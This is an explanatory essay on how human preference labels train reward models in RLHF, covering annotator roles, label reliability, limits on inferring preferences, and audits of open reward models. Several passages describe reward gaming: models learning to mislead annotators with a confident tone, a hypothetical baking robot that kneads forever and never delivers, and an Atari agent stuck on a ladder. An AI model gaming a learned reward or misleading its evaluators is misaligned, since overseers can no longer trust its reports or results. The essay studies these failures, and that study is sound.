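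These annotators also had reason to guess what OpenAI wanted. The researchers favoured applicants who agreed with their rankings at least 75% of the time, and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the annotators and of the customers who sent in prompts. The annotators seldom knew how a customer planned to use an answer, so they had to infer the customer's intention from the prompt. Selection doesn't seem to explain how often they agreed with one another, because a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed slightly more often (77% against 73%).

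Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its annotators talked with a model, chose one of two replies at each turn, and continued from that reply. The researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected regular annotators for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement. The researchers later found that their own labels matched the annotators' only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They had told annotators that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the annotators often preferred answers with links that didn't work.

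Because these annotators wrote the messages themselves, their picks are more like a shopper's purchases than the picks of OpenAI's contractors are. But for a second dataset, they tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more *harmful* of the two, which doesn't show what they wanted a chatbot to say. The meaning of a click on one of two answers therefore depends on the question the annotator was asked.

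Some later projects asked annotators narrower questions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, paid experts $250 an hour and told them to look for major errors and omissions. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) showed annotators a reference answer and put correctness first. Length, fluency and politeness counted only if the answers were otherwise tied, and annotators could also declare a tie or say they couldn't judge. These labels are much easier to read as evidence of accuracy, though both projects collected them to test models rather than train them.

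Annotators can apply different standards even to a narrow question. For *BenchPreS* (2026), they judged whether a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences in a given setting, such as a formal letter. *BenchPreS* kept only the cases on which all three annotators agreed. It dropped, for example, cases where some thought an unusual layout made a text more readable and others thought it improper. Removing the cases where people's standards differ makes the remaining labels more reliable.

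### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what role they want annotators to play. Besides evidence and authority, he describes a role he calls extension, in which annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Each role has different consequences for how to run a project.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to treat disagreement | Whether the designer may overrule |
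|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | As error; a simple majority will usually do | Yes, freely |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that someone is wrong | Yes, if she has better evidence |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | As part of the finding, so the shares should be kept | Yes, if she has better evidence of those views |
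| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | As normal; a fair procedure must settle it | Not merely because she disagrees |

Suppose a developer prefers the frank answer to the business question, but 88 of her 100 annotators picked the flattering one. If their job was extension, they failed. She can discard their labels, then write clearer instructions or hire people who think more like her. But if she had preferred the flattering answer, the same reasoning would have led her to discard the 12 labels for the frank one.

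If she wants evidence about whether the business can survive, she should have chosen people who can read a table of costs. Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes when majorities are reliable. The majority of 101 independent annotators will be right about 98% of the time if each has a 60% chance of being right, but wrong about 98% of the time if each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because praise misleads them. In that case, a single accountant's label could reasonably outweigh the 88.

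She might instead want evidence about how people receive praise. In that case, the 88 to 12 split is the result she was looking for, and recording only that flattery won would lose information. The business's loss on every sale would be no reason to overrule these annotators, because they weren't reporting on its accounts.

If the 100 were a representative panel whose decisions the company had agreed to accept, their verdict would have authority, and she would have a reason to comply with it even if she thought it bad advice. Coyne adds that a panel's discretion may have limits, and that its verdict must still be a reasonable view of the value in question. He also doubts that being an annotator is enough to give one person any authority. Contractors whom a company picks for agreeing with it would have an even weaker claim to authority.

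Coyne classes OpenAI's project as extension, and the researchers' statement supports this well. He classes Anthropic's as evidence, partly because its researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". This classification is less clear, because letting annotators interpret "helpful" as they chose could equally yield evidence about what such people happen to like. He finds some inconsistency in both projects. OpenAI asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, as if it wanted knowledge the researchers lacked. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its annotators on Slack, which mixed the researchers' opinions into the evidence.

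Coyne also thinks that many instructions leave annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, their own views or their community's. If so, a dataset may contain labels based on all three, and some apparent disagreement may come from people answering different questions. He suggests that this partly explains why annotators often agree so little, but he doesn't test the idea.

Coyne proposes splitting the task up. Annotators would need factual evidence to judge whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, and evidence of a community's standards to judge whether a word is offensive. He would mostly leave a chatbot's tone to its designers and refer political controversies to a body with authority. For the business question, this might mean asking accountants whether the plan is viable and letting the company decide how blunt to be. Someone would still have to weigh accuracy against kindness,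 and he acknowledges that his proposal does not say who.

The choice of role also affects who is responsible for a bad answer. If a company says it follows the public's judgement but selects and corrects annotators until they agree with its staff, it remains responsible for bad answers even though it appears to share that responsibility.

### What makes a label wrong

If annotators act as an extension of the designers, a label is wrong when it differs from what the designers would have chosen. If annotators supply evidence about a community, a label is wrong when the community thinks otherwise. In both cases, changing what those people believe or want would change which labels are correct. If a panel of annotators has the authority to decide, its verdict has no separate standard to match, so the panel can exceed its powers or vote unfairly, but it can't be mistaken in the way a witness can.

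Evidence about a fact is different. If the label reports that the business is sound, it is wrong even if the annotators, the designers and the public all wanted the plan to succeed, because each sale will lose money whatever anyone hopes. No other role allows a label to be wrong about something beyond anyone's wishes. (Designers who use extension may themselves want to track an independent fact. Coyne says they should then choose annotators for their ability to track it, in which case the annotators are really supplying evidence.)

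This still doesn't show that value is independent of desire, since the mistake may matter only because the user wants the business to survive. Coyne allows that annotators might also supply evidence about moral facts, but Hobbes would deny that such facts exist. As Coyne says, choosing the right role for annotators is effectively a metaethical question about what kind of thing a moral standard is.

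### L. A. Paul on the backflip

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related doubt about the experiment where Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, had described it in a talk at Yale. According to the transcript in *A philosopher's critique of RLHF*, an online forum post, Paul observed that the people comparing the clips already knew what a backflip was, so they could recognise the better attempt. She thought the real problem was entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic, a president who doesn't follow the rule of law, or the arrival of the internet, which can change so much that earlier judgements about what is better no longer hold.

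Christian replied by bringing up models that estimate their own uncertainty. Paul answered that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is different from meeting something you can't classify. In the comments, one reader objected that developers could use RLHF to train a model to ask questions whenever it was confused about people's preferences. Another defended Paul by distinguishing two kinds of comparison, which Paul's question had not done. In some comparisons, the right answer is obvious to a person and the machine only has to find it. In others, several answers are compatible with everything people have wanted so far, and picking one settles the matter.

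The backflip comparison is of the first kind, and so is the question of whether the business will lose money. Whether its owner should keep it going as an expensive hobby may be a question of the second kind. If so, annotators have no fact to report, and it would be a mistake to treat their disagreement as a noisy measurement of one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits both kinds of label in the same way and ignores who made the choice, which matters a lot when choosing settles the question. The owner can settle what to do with his savings by making a choice, which a contractor can't do for him.

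### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Some labels may not reflect any view at all. Survey research has found since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on this research. It calls such answers non-attitudes and distinguishes them from genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, and artefacts of the task such as careless reading.

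To look for these, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, an open dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, and found 683 cases where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers then examined the 44 inconsistent cases in which the two exchanges were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, and the scores in about 80% of the original pairs differed by less than 15 points, so the result doesn't show that most labels reflect non-attitudes. They also concede that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences.

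PluriHarms is a dataset in which people score how harmful requests are. In about 17% of pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, the same person gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

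Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't random noise, because the less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. But someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of this gap may come from the scale. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore favour people who rate almost everything as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would improve reward models. An annotator can also be consistently wrong, for example by always preferring praise to accurate advice.

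### How well annotators catch errors

When a comparison has a correct answer, researchers can check how often annotators find it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of online workers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers estimated that refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misreporting of the information supplied lowered it much less.

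The workers were paying attention. When the researchers slipped in a text written for a different prompt, the workers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these texts as less factual, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request. Apparently, once they had a poor impression of a text, they expected it to contain mistakes.

In a second experiment, on 1,500 texts, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more assertively or more cautiously. They carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared the results with the workers' labels. The workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. The workers also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. (These figures exclude refusals,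 which were much more common when models wrote cautiously.) Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated, at 0.68.

Hosking and colleagues admit that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. The comparison also doesn't separate a lack of time from a lack of expertise, since the researchers probably had more of both. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a confident tone can hide errors from attentive people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the same problem among common sources of error in preference data and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies, although these make each label more expensive. The errors matter more once developers train a model on the labels, because the model can learn to mislead annotators.

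Experts don't always agree either. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons between research reports, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's contractors did on a rather different task. Corrected for chance, agreement was higher in law (0.50) and science (0.48) than in daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Disagreement can mean different things in different subjects. When two experts disagree about what a law requires, at least one is probably wrong, but two people who disagree about a description of a painting may both be right.

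Good criteria can matter as much as expertise. *RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced annotators label the same 100 comparisons under two sets of written criteria. Their labels matched the benchmark's 92% of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61% of the time, not far above chance, with criteria written by Google's Gemini model. The sample is small, and matching the benchmark isn't the same as being right, but the same annotators were much less reliable with worse instructions.

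### When an AI model supplies the labels

*RubricBench* also had Gemini do the labelling. Gemini matched the benchmark 83% of the time with the human criteria and 54% with the generated ones. In this test, the source of the criteria made a much bigger difference than whether a person or a model applied them.

Developers who use a model as the annotator still depend on whoever writes its instructions. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model label harmlessness using a short list of written principles. Coyne sees this as a mixture of roles, in which the designers extend their own judgement by choosing the principles, while the model draws on its training text for evidence about what words such as "harmful" mean and how people apply them.

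Developers don't use a model's labels to find out which answers it would enjoy, so the labels don't report an annotator's desire. A model also can't have authority as a representative member of the public, though the people who choose its principles might. Coyne describes a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group of people, rather than the designers, writes the principles. The model then applies that group's judgement, much as contractors apply a company's.

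A model may often give better evidence about facts than a contractor. It could quickly work out that each sale loses money, and its work doesn't suffer from fatigue late in the day. But a thousand labels from one model are not independent. If the model favours flattery, all its labels will tend to share that bias, and Condorcet's theorem no longer gives any reason to trust the majority. Models can also be erratic. *BenchPreS* first tried language models as annotators, found their judgements inconsistent in cases that depended on context, and used people instead.

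Checking a model's labels against human labels can favor the worse model when the human labels are wrong. A model that correctly rejected the flattering business advice would agree with only 12 of the 100 annotators, so it would look much less reliable than a model that chose the flattering advice, as the other 88 did.

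## What can be inferred from choices

A developer who has only annotators' choices must infer what produced them. Economists call this general problem identification. Rawat defines it as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that predict the same observations. Several results limit what anyone can identify from choices, and most hold no matter how many choices people make.

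### What Boltzmann choice assumes about mistakes

Researchers still commonly assume Boltzmann choice, under which P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]). *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, uses it both for people who demonstrate a task and for those who compare two attempts at it. Under this formula, the worse a mistake is, the less often people make it. With β at 1, a person picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if it is worse by 1 unit, but less than 1% of the time if it is worse by 5.

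This is often sensible, since people misjudge which of two flats is better more easily when the flats are similar. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also reports more formal defences. One is that, among the probability distributions that match certain features of a person's behaviour, this one requires the fewest assumptions about everything else. Another derives the formula by modelling a person who must spend energy to find out which option is best.

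But for any positive β, the formula implies that a person picks the worse of two options less than half the time. If 88 of 100 annotators pick the flattering answer to the business question, the formula implies that the flattering answer has the higher utility. It can account for a few people choosing wrongly, but not for most people making the same mistake.

Choices between two options depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility. An 88% share fits a difference of 2 with β at 1, or a difference of 20 with β at 0.1, so an annotator who cares a great deal but is distracted can look the same as one who cares little but pays close attention. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because the program then gives too much weight to each slip. It also found that fitting β to the person gives a usable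 approximation to many known biases, which supports using the formula. However, lowering β only makes the program learn less from someone's choices, and never leads it to conclude the opposite of what they suggest.

Some mistakes need a model other than Boltzmann choice. Suppose a man gains 3 units of enjoyment from a night out and loses 5 when the bill arrives next month, but he gives next month no thought, so he always goes out. A program that assumed Boltzmann choice would infer that he minds the bill less than he enjoys the evening, whereas one that modelled him as short-sighted would infer only that he enjoys the evening. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared these approaches on random decision problems and in a driving environment. Assuming Boltzmann choice when the person was short-sighted led to poor inferences. Modelling the right type of irrationality helped a lot in many cases,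 even when its assumed degree was wrong.

Researchers could therefore try to learn people's mistakes along with their wants. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if a model of choice can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. This suggests testing models of choice on tasks where researchers already know what people want. On other tasks, researchers can't run this test and have to infer both the wants and the mistakes from the same behaviour.

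### A rational agent and its mirror image

The two-option form of the Boltzmann formula, σ(β(U(A) − U(B))), gives the same result if both β and the utilities change sign. A person who reliably picks what she wants therefore makes the same choices as a person with opposite desires who reliably picks what she wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem doesn't depend on the formula. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her reasoning, biases and errors. An observer can at best learn her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, and any pair for which p(R) = π fits it perfectly. Take a woman who always orders tea when she could have coffee. At least three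 pairs fit:

- She wants tea and picks what she wants.
- She wants coffee and picks what she wants least.
- She wants nothing in particular, and would order tea whatever she wanted.

The third pair shows why behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Any R fits the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores R and produces that behaviour. Watching her in more cafés won't help, because all three pairs predict exactly what she does. Asking her won't help either, because her answer is more behaviour, and the planner in the second pair would also make her say that she likes tea.

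When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Turning a pair (p, R) into its mirror image (−p, −R) adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the two are almost equally simple. Absurd pairs like the third are among the simplest, because they need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. A sensible pair needs a longer program, which might have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it seems to sway them more over chocolate than over wine.

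Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that counting running time as well as program length makes little difference. Their argument about simplicity has two weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is very short. Their claim that sensible accounts are complex also rests on qualitative arguments, and they label it a conjecture. Their claim about the mirror image is stronger, since it requires only a language in which minus signs add little to a program's length.

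Methods for inferring rewards return one reward function because their designers add a rule for choosing among those that fit the observed choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several such rules, including some based on entropy. The fact that a rule selects a reward function is not evidence that the person has it.

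Nobody seriously believes that people pursue the opposite of what they want, but the result matters because the same ambiguity arises in more ordinary cases. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Only one hand would beat hers, and Bob is unlikely to have it, but he has been betting as if he does. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of how he has been betting. These wants are opposites in this hand, and both explanations are believable. Similarly, the 88 annotators may want praise and have picked it knowingly, or they may want sound advice and have been misled by the praise.

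In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who interprets her behaviour this way already assumes a good deal about how people pursue what they want. Inspecting how she decides might also help, but someone would have to establish what the "symbols" in her brain stand for.

People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation. They describe this as an instance of David Hume's argument that what ought to be can't be inferred from what is. The comparison is a little loose, since what a person wants is itself a fact. It fits better if a person's "reward function" means what an AI system ought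 to pursue on their behalf.

### Assuming that people reason well within limits

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest narrowing the possible explanations for people's choices by assuming resource rationality, which means that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Under this assumption, many apparent biases are predictable ways of saving effort. Habits, for example, let people act without planning when time is short.

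The assumption affects how much a program can learn from each choice. A woman who spends two seconds choosing toothpaste and two weeks choosing a car reveals more about what she wants from a car than from toothpaste. The assumption also allows for failed plans. If a man walks to a shop that closed last week, a program can infer that he wanted to buy something, even though he couldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the assumption "may avoid" the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised, whereas a preference for simplicity does not.

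The proposal rules out the mirror image, a person who pursues the opposite of what she wants, because it assumes that people reason well enough for their thinking to serve their wants. Limits on time and effort alone would not exclude her, since she could act against her wants just as quickly. The assumption is reasonable, and most people make it about everyone they meet, but they don't learn it from the behaviour they observe.

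Even so, some odd explanations remain possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, or she may value nothing except buying exactly ten apples followed by two oranges. They suggest treating a want as less plausible if it is very hard to compute or act on, but this one is easy to compute. Ruling it out requires a further assumption about what people tend to want.

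Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version of this idea in which biases would have been efficient in the environments where people evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is weaker against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who need to assume only that people now try to save mental effort.

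Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that part of their approach's appeal is normative. The approach connects a person's preferences with how she would act if she were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. For the contractors who compared video clips in a few seconds, it would justify giving each choice less weight, but it wouldn't reveal which clip they would have chosen if they had had an hour to decide.

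### Scores from different prompts

Even if annotators never made a mistake, their comparisons would leave part of the reward score undetermined, because a developer can add any constant to all the scores for one prompt without changing a single prediction. Suppose that 88% of annotators prefer one answer on each of two prompts:

| | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Business question, first set of scores | 2 | 0 |
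| Request for a poem, first set of scores | 2 | 0 |
| Business question, second set of scores | 2 | 0 |
| Request for a poem, second set of scores | 102 | 100 |

Both sets fit the labels equally well. In the first, the preferred answers are equally good, and in the second, even the worse poem is far better than any advice about the business. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it will learn some relation between its scores for the poems and for the advice, but the labels don't test that relation.

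Developers can fix the constant by convention. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on large scores so that the fit has a unique solution. If a developer applied this penalty to each prompt separately, the scores for every prompt would average zero, whether its answers were all excellent or all useless.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of freedom unproblematic because it leaves the ranking of options unchanged. They are right when the task is to rank answers to one prompt. The freedom is also harmless when a developer compares two chatbots on the same prompts, because the constants added to each prompt's scores cancel. It becomes a problem if she treats the score as absolute, for example by having the chatbot decline to answer whenever its best answer scores below 1. More comparisons of the same kind can't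 justify that threshold. She could instead ask annotators whether each answer is good enough to send, but that requires a standard for "good enough".

### Differences between annotators that the data omit

A reward model usually receives the prompt and the answers but not the identity of the annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority badly need to know about it.

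Suppose that 60% of students prefer answer A, which leaves the grant out, by 1 unit. The other 40% prefer answer B, which explains it, by 10 units. Each student reliably picks the answer she prefers, and the answer she likes less is worth 0 to her. Then

fitted gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of A

mean utility of A = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

mean utility of B = 0.4 × 10 = 4

The reward model therefore favours A, although B has the higher mean. Even if B were worth 1,000 units to the minority, the fit would be the same, because each student still contributes one pick.

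Random mistakes would change this result. If each student followed the Boltzmann formula with β at 1, those who barely prefer A would sometimes pick B, while those who need B would almost never pick A. A would then win only about 44% of the comparisons, and B would score about 0.25 higher. So noise can carry some information about how much people care, but much less once preferences are strong, because someone who prefers B by 10 units already picks it nearly every time.

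With more than two answers, the result depends on a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that annotators prefer it to the other answers. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The rankings match because, apart from the effect of any penalty, the best fit makes each answer's predicted share of wins equal its actual share, and a higher score always means a higher predicted share.

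This rule can overturn a majority. Suppose the students also see answer C, a clumsy explanation of the grant. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, while the 40% rank them B, C, A, because even a clumsy explanation is more useful to them than none.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

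A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B has the highest Borda count, and its fitted score is about 0.3 higher than A's. With only A and B in the data, A's score was 0.41 higher than B's. The order reversed because the developer added a third answer that everyone thinks is worse than B, even though nobody's opinion of A or B changed. The choice of which answers to show annotators can therefore affect which one the chatbot learns to give.

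The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average share of wins would fall to 40% and A would have the highest score again. An annotator who understands the procedure may therefore pick the answer she thinks is worse in order to influence the chatbot.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks answers correctly by mean utility if the hidden differences behave like random noise that is independent and identically distributed across answers, with a fairly ordinary distribution. Passing moods might come close to meeting these conditions, but income doesn't because it shifts opinions about the grant in a consistent direction.

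They also prove that no method can always recover the order of mean utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Reversing the strengths of preference in the first example shows why. If the 60% prefer A by 10 units and the 40% prefer B by 1, A has a mean utility of 6 and B has 0.4. A is now the better answer by this standard, although every label is the same as before.

It doesn't follow that reward models should maximise mean utility. That would give great influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. It would also require comparing one student's 10 units with another's, and economists have long disagreed about whether such comparisons make sense. The result is better read as a warning that a fitted score isn't an average of how much people want something.

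To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on comparisons from Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. For one version of their model, the figure was 32% when they used its average score, but 13% when they used a score near the bottom of its range. The range can show that an answer is contentious, but using the bottom of it is a decision to be cautious. That seems right for harmful answers but would count against the grant explanation that most students dislike.

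### Means scored as ends

People also choose things for their consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, an AI assistant should cook them more often. But she may dislike them and want to be healthy, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. Socrates made a similar point about patients who take painful medicine only to get well.

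The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people compare two video clips by the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider the "value" of the situation at the end of each clip, meaning the reward they expect to follow. People would then prefer a clip that ends with a robot close to its goal over one in which the robot wanders away, even if neither robot has achieved anything yet.

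They prove that the reward the standard method learns from such choices equals the expected future value, apart from one constant, if each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, chains of comparisons connect all the situations, and the data are unlimited. In this simple case, more data therefore makes the model estimate the wrong quantity more accurately.

This can be harmful, even though people do want a system to make progress. Marklund and colleagues show why with an example that has three situations. A baking robot waits for orders, with a 1% chance of one arriving each minute. When an order comes, the robot spends a minute kneading dough, for a reward of −1, and then a minute delivering bread, for a reward of 100. Then it waits again. If it fills every order, its average reward is about 0.97 per minute.

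An owner who chooses between clips by what they lead to will strongly prefer kneading to waiting. In the fitted model, kneading scores about 97 more than waiting, and delivery scores only about 2 more than kneading. A robot trained on these scores scores highest by kneading forever and never delivering the bread, because delivery sends it back to a long wait. The owner then loses 1 unit a minute, which is the worst possible result.

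A smaller mistake can also cause this. If the model scored everything correctly except kneading, which it gave 5 units instead of −1, the robot would get 5 units a minute by kneading forever and only about 1 by filling orders. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, mixing even a little future value into the reward produces the worst possible behaviour if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to return to.

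The proof covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real systems. They expect similar trouble where a system can't reach the goal often but can easily repeat a step towards it. A 2018 experiment on Atari games, which they cite, provides some evidence. An agent trained on human feedback had to climb a ladder to reach a key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists begin by asking patients to hold off washing for a minute, so a reward model trained on their transcripts might score that first step highly. The AI therapist could then keep asking patients to wait a minute without ever curing them.

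This therapist is hypothetical. The result applies less directly to a chatbot whose developers score each answer once, because it can't collect the same reward repeatedly within an answer. The result could matter more for systems that earn reward over long conversations or tasks. Even without a loop, a reward model that scores vegetables highly hasn't learned whether Alice likes them, and may recommend them when something else would be better for her health.

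Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a repair that he and Marklund proposed earlier. The model scores a clip by its reward plus the expected value of its final situation, rather than by reward alone, and learns both quantities from people's choices. This is a better assumption about how people choose. However, Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from expected value perfectly may be too difficult, and that in their example a slight error is enough to cause problems. The method also depends on people's expectations. If Alice wrongly believes that a fruit juice is healthy, her choices will reveal the value she expects from it, which may be quite different from the value it brings her.

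### What more data can repair

More labels of the same kind average out random mistakes and some differences between annotators, but not a mistake that most annotators share. A reward model that fit the labels perfectly would still omit the strength of preferences and confuse means with ends.

Some of these problems call for different data. A developer can record each annotator's income and instructions. She can ask the students how much they care about the grant. She can also study people's mistakes on tasks where she can be fairly confident what they want, such as puzzles with a cash prize, and use what she learns to interpret their choices elsewhere. Each step relies on an assumption, such as that people mean the same thing by "very important", or that they are as short-sighted about their health as about money. Researchers can at least look for evidence on these assumptions.

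Other assumptions are normative. Suppose a man buys cigarettes every day and says every day that he wants to stop. A developer could treat the purchases as his real preference, or treat them as weakness and go by what he says. Even if she knew everything he would ever do and say, she would still have to decide which her system should act on. Combining the students' preferences requires a similar decision. Mean utility, the Borda count and simple majority weight people's preferences differently, and choosing between them is a question of fairness.

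Whether Alice wants vegetables for their own sake is closer to an ordinary fact about her, although her choices may not be enough to determine it. If a developer could separate all of Alice's ends from her means, and her wants from her mistakes, the developer would have an accurate account of what Alice desires. Hobbes would say that this is all there is to know about what is good for her, while Aquinas would say that Alice could still be wrong about what is good for her.

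## What trained reward models are found to reward

Anyone with a copy of a reward model can give it a prompt and an answer and read the score. Researchers have done this to look for scoring patterns that no developer intended. Most published work examines fairly small open models, so its findings may not hold for the reward models behind commercial chatbots.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and collected scores for every possible one-token answer. A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, often a word or part of one. Models built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000, including emoji and scraps of code. Nine of the ten models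 were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the leading model of its size.

Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-scoring entries were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's were mostly broken code. Both sets also included words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals".

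The wording of the prompt affected how finely the models separated answers. When the prompt asked for the greatest or best thing, scores usually varied more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though the effect was clear in only five of the ten models. Christian and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people chose between an exciting holiday with serious drawbacks and a blander one. People tended to pick the exciting holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Because developers ask annotators which answer is better, not which is worse, reward models may learn to distinguish good answers more finely than bad ones.

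A few answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well both when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. Many others scored badly on both prompts. A reward score therefore partly measures whether a text resembles something a chatbot ought to say. This affects how to interpret the low scores for minority groups. In searches for longer answers, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both prompts, which looks more like a penalty on the word than a low rating of the people. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear often in the harmful answers that annotators reject. If so, annotators who rejected insults to a group unintentionally helped train a model that penalises mentions of the group. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by changing the training data.

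Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how pleasant each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten models for the worst-thing prompt but in only two for the best-thing prompt. Christian and colleagues think this unintended tendency may have come from the language model that each reward model started from.

The researchers compared the scores with human judgements from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two entries from Wikipedia and say which they rank higher. The data covered about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 people. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the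 human ranking agreed on about 65% of pairs, and two reward models on about 78%.

Some of the differences are large. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" ranked about 200th among the visitors and averaged about 6,600th among the models. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models, and "Sports bra" ranked first in one.

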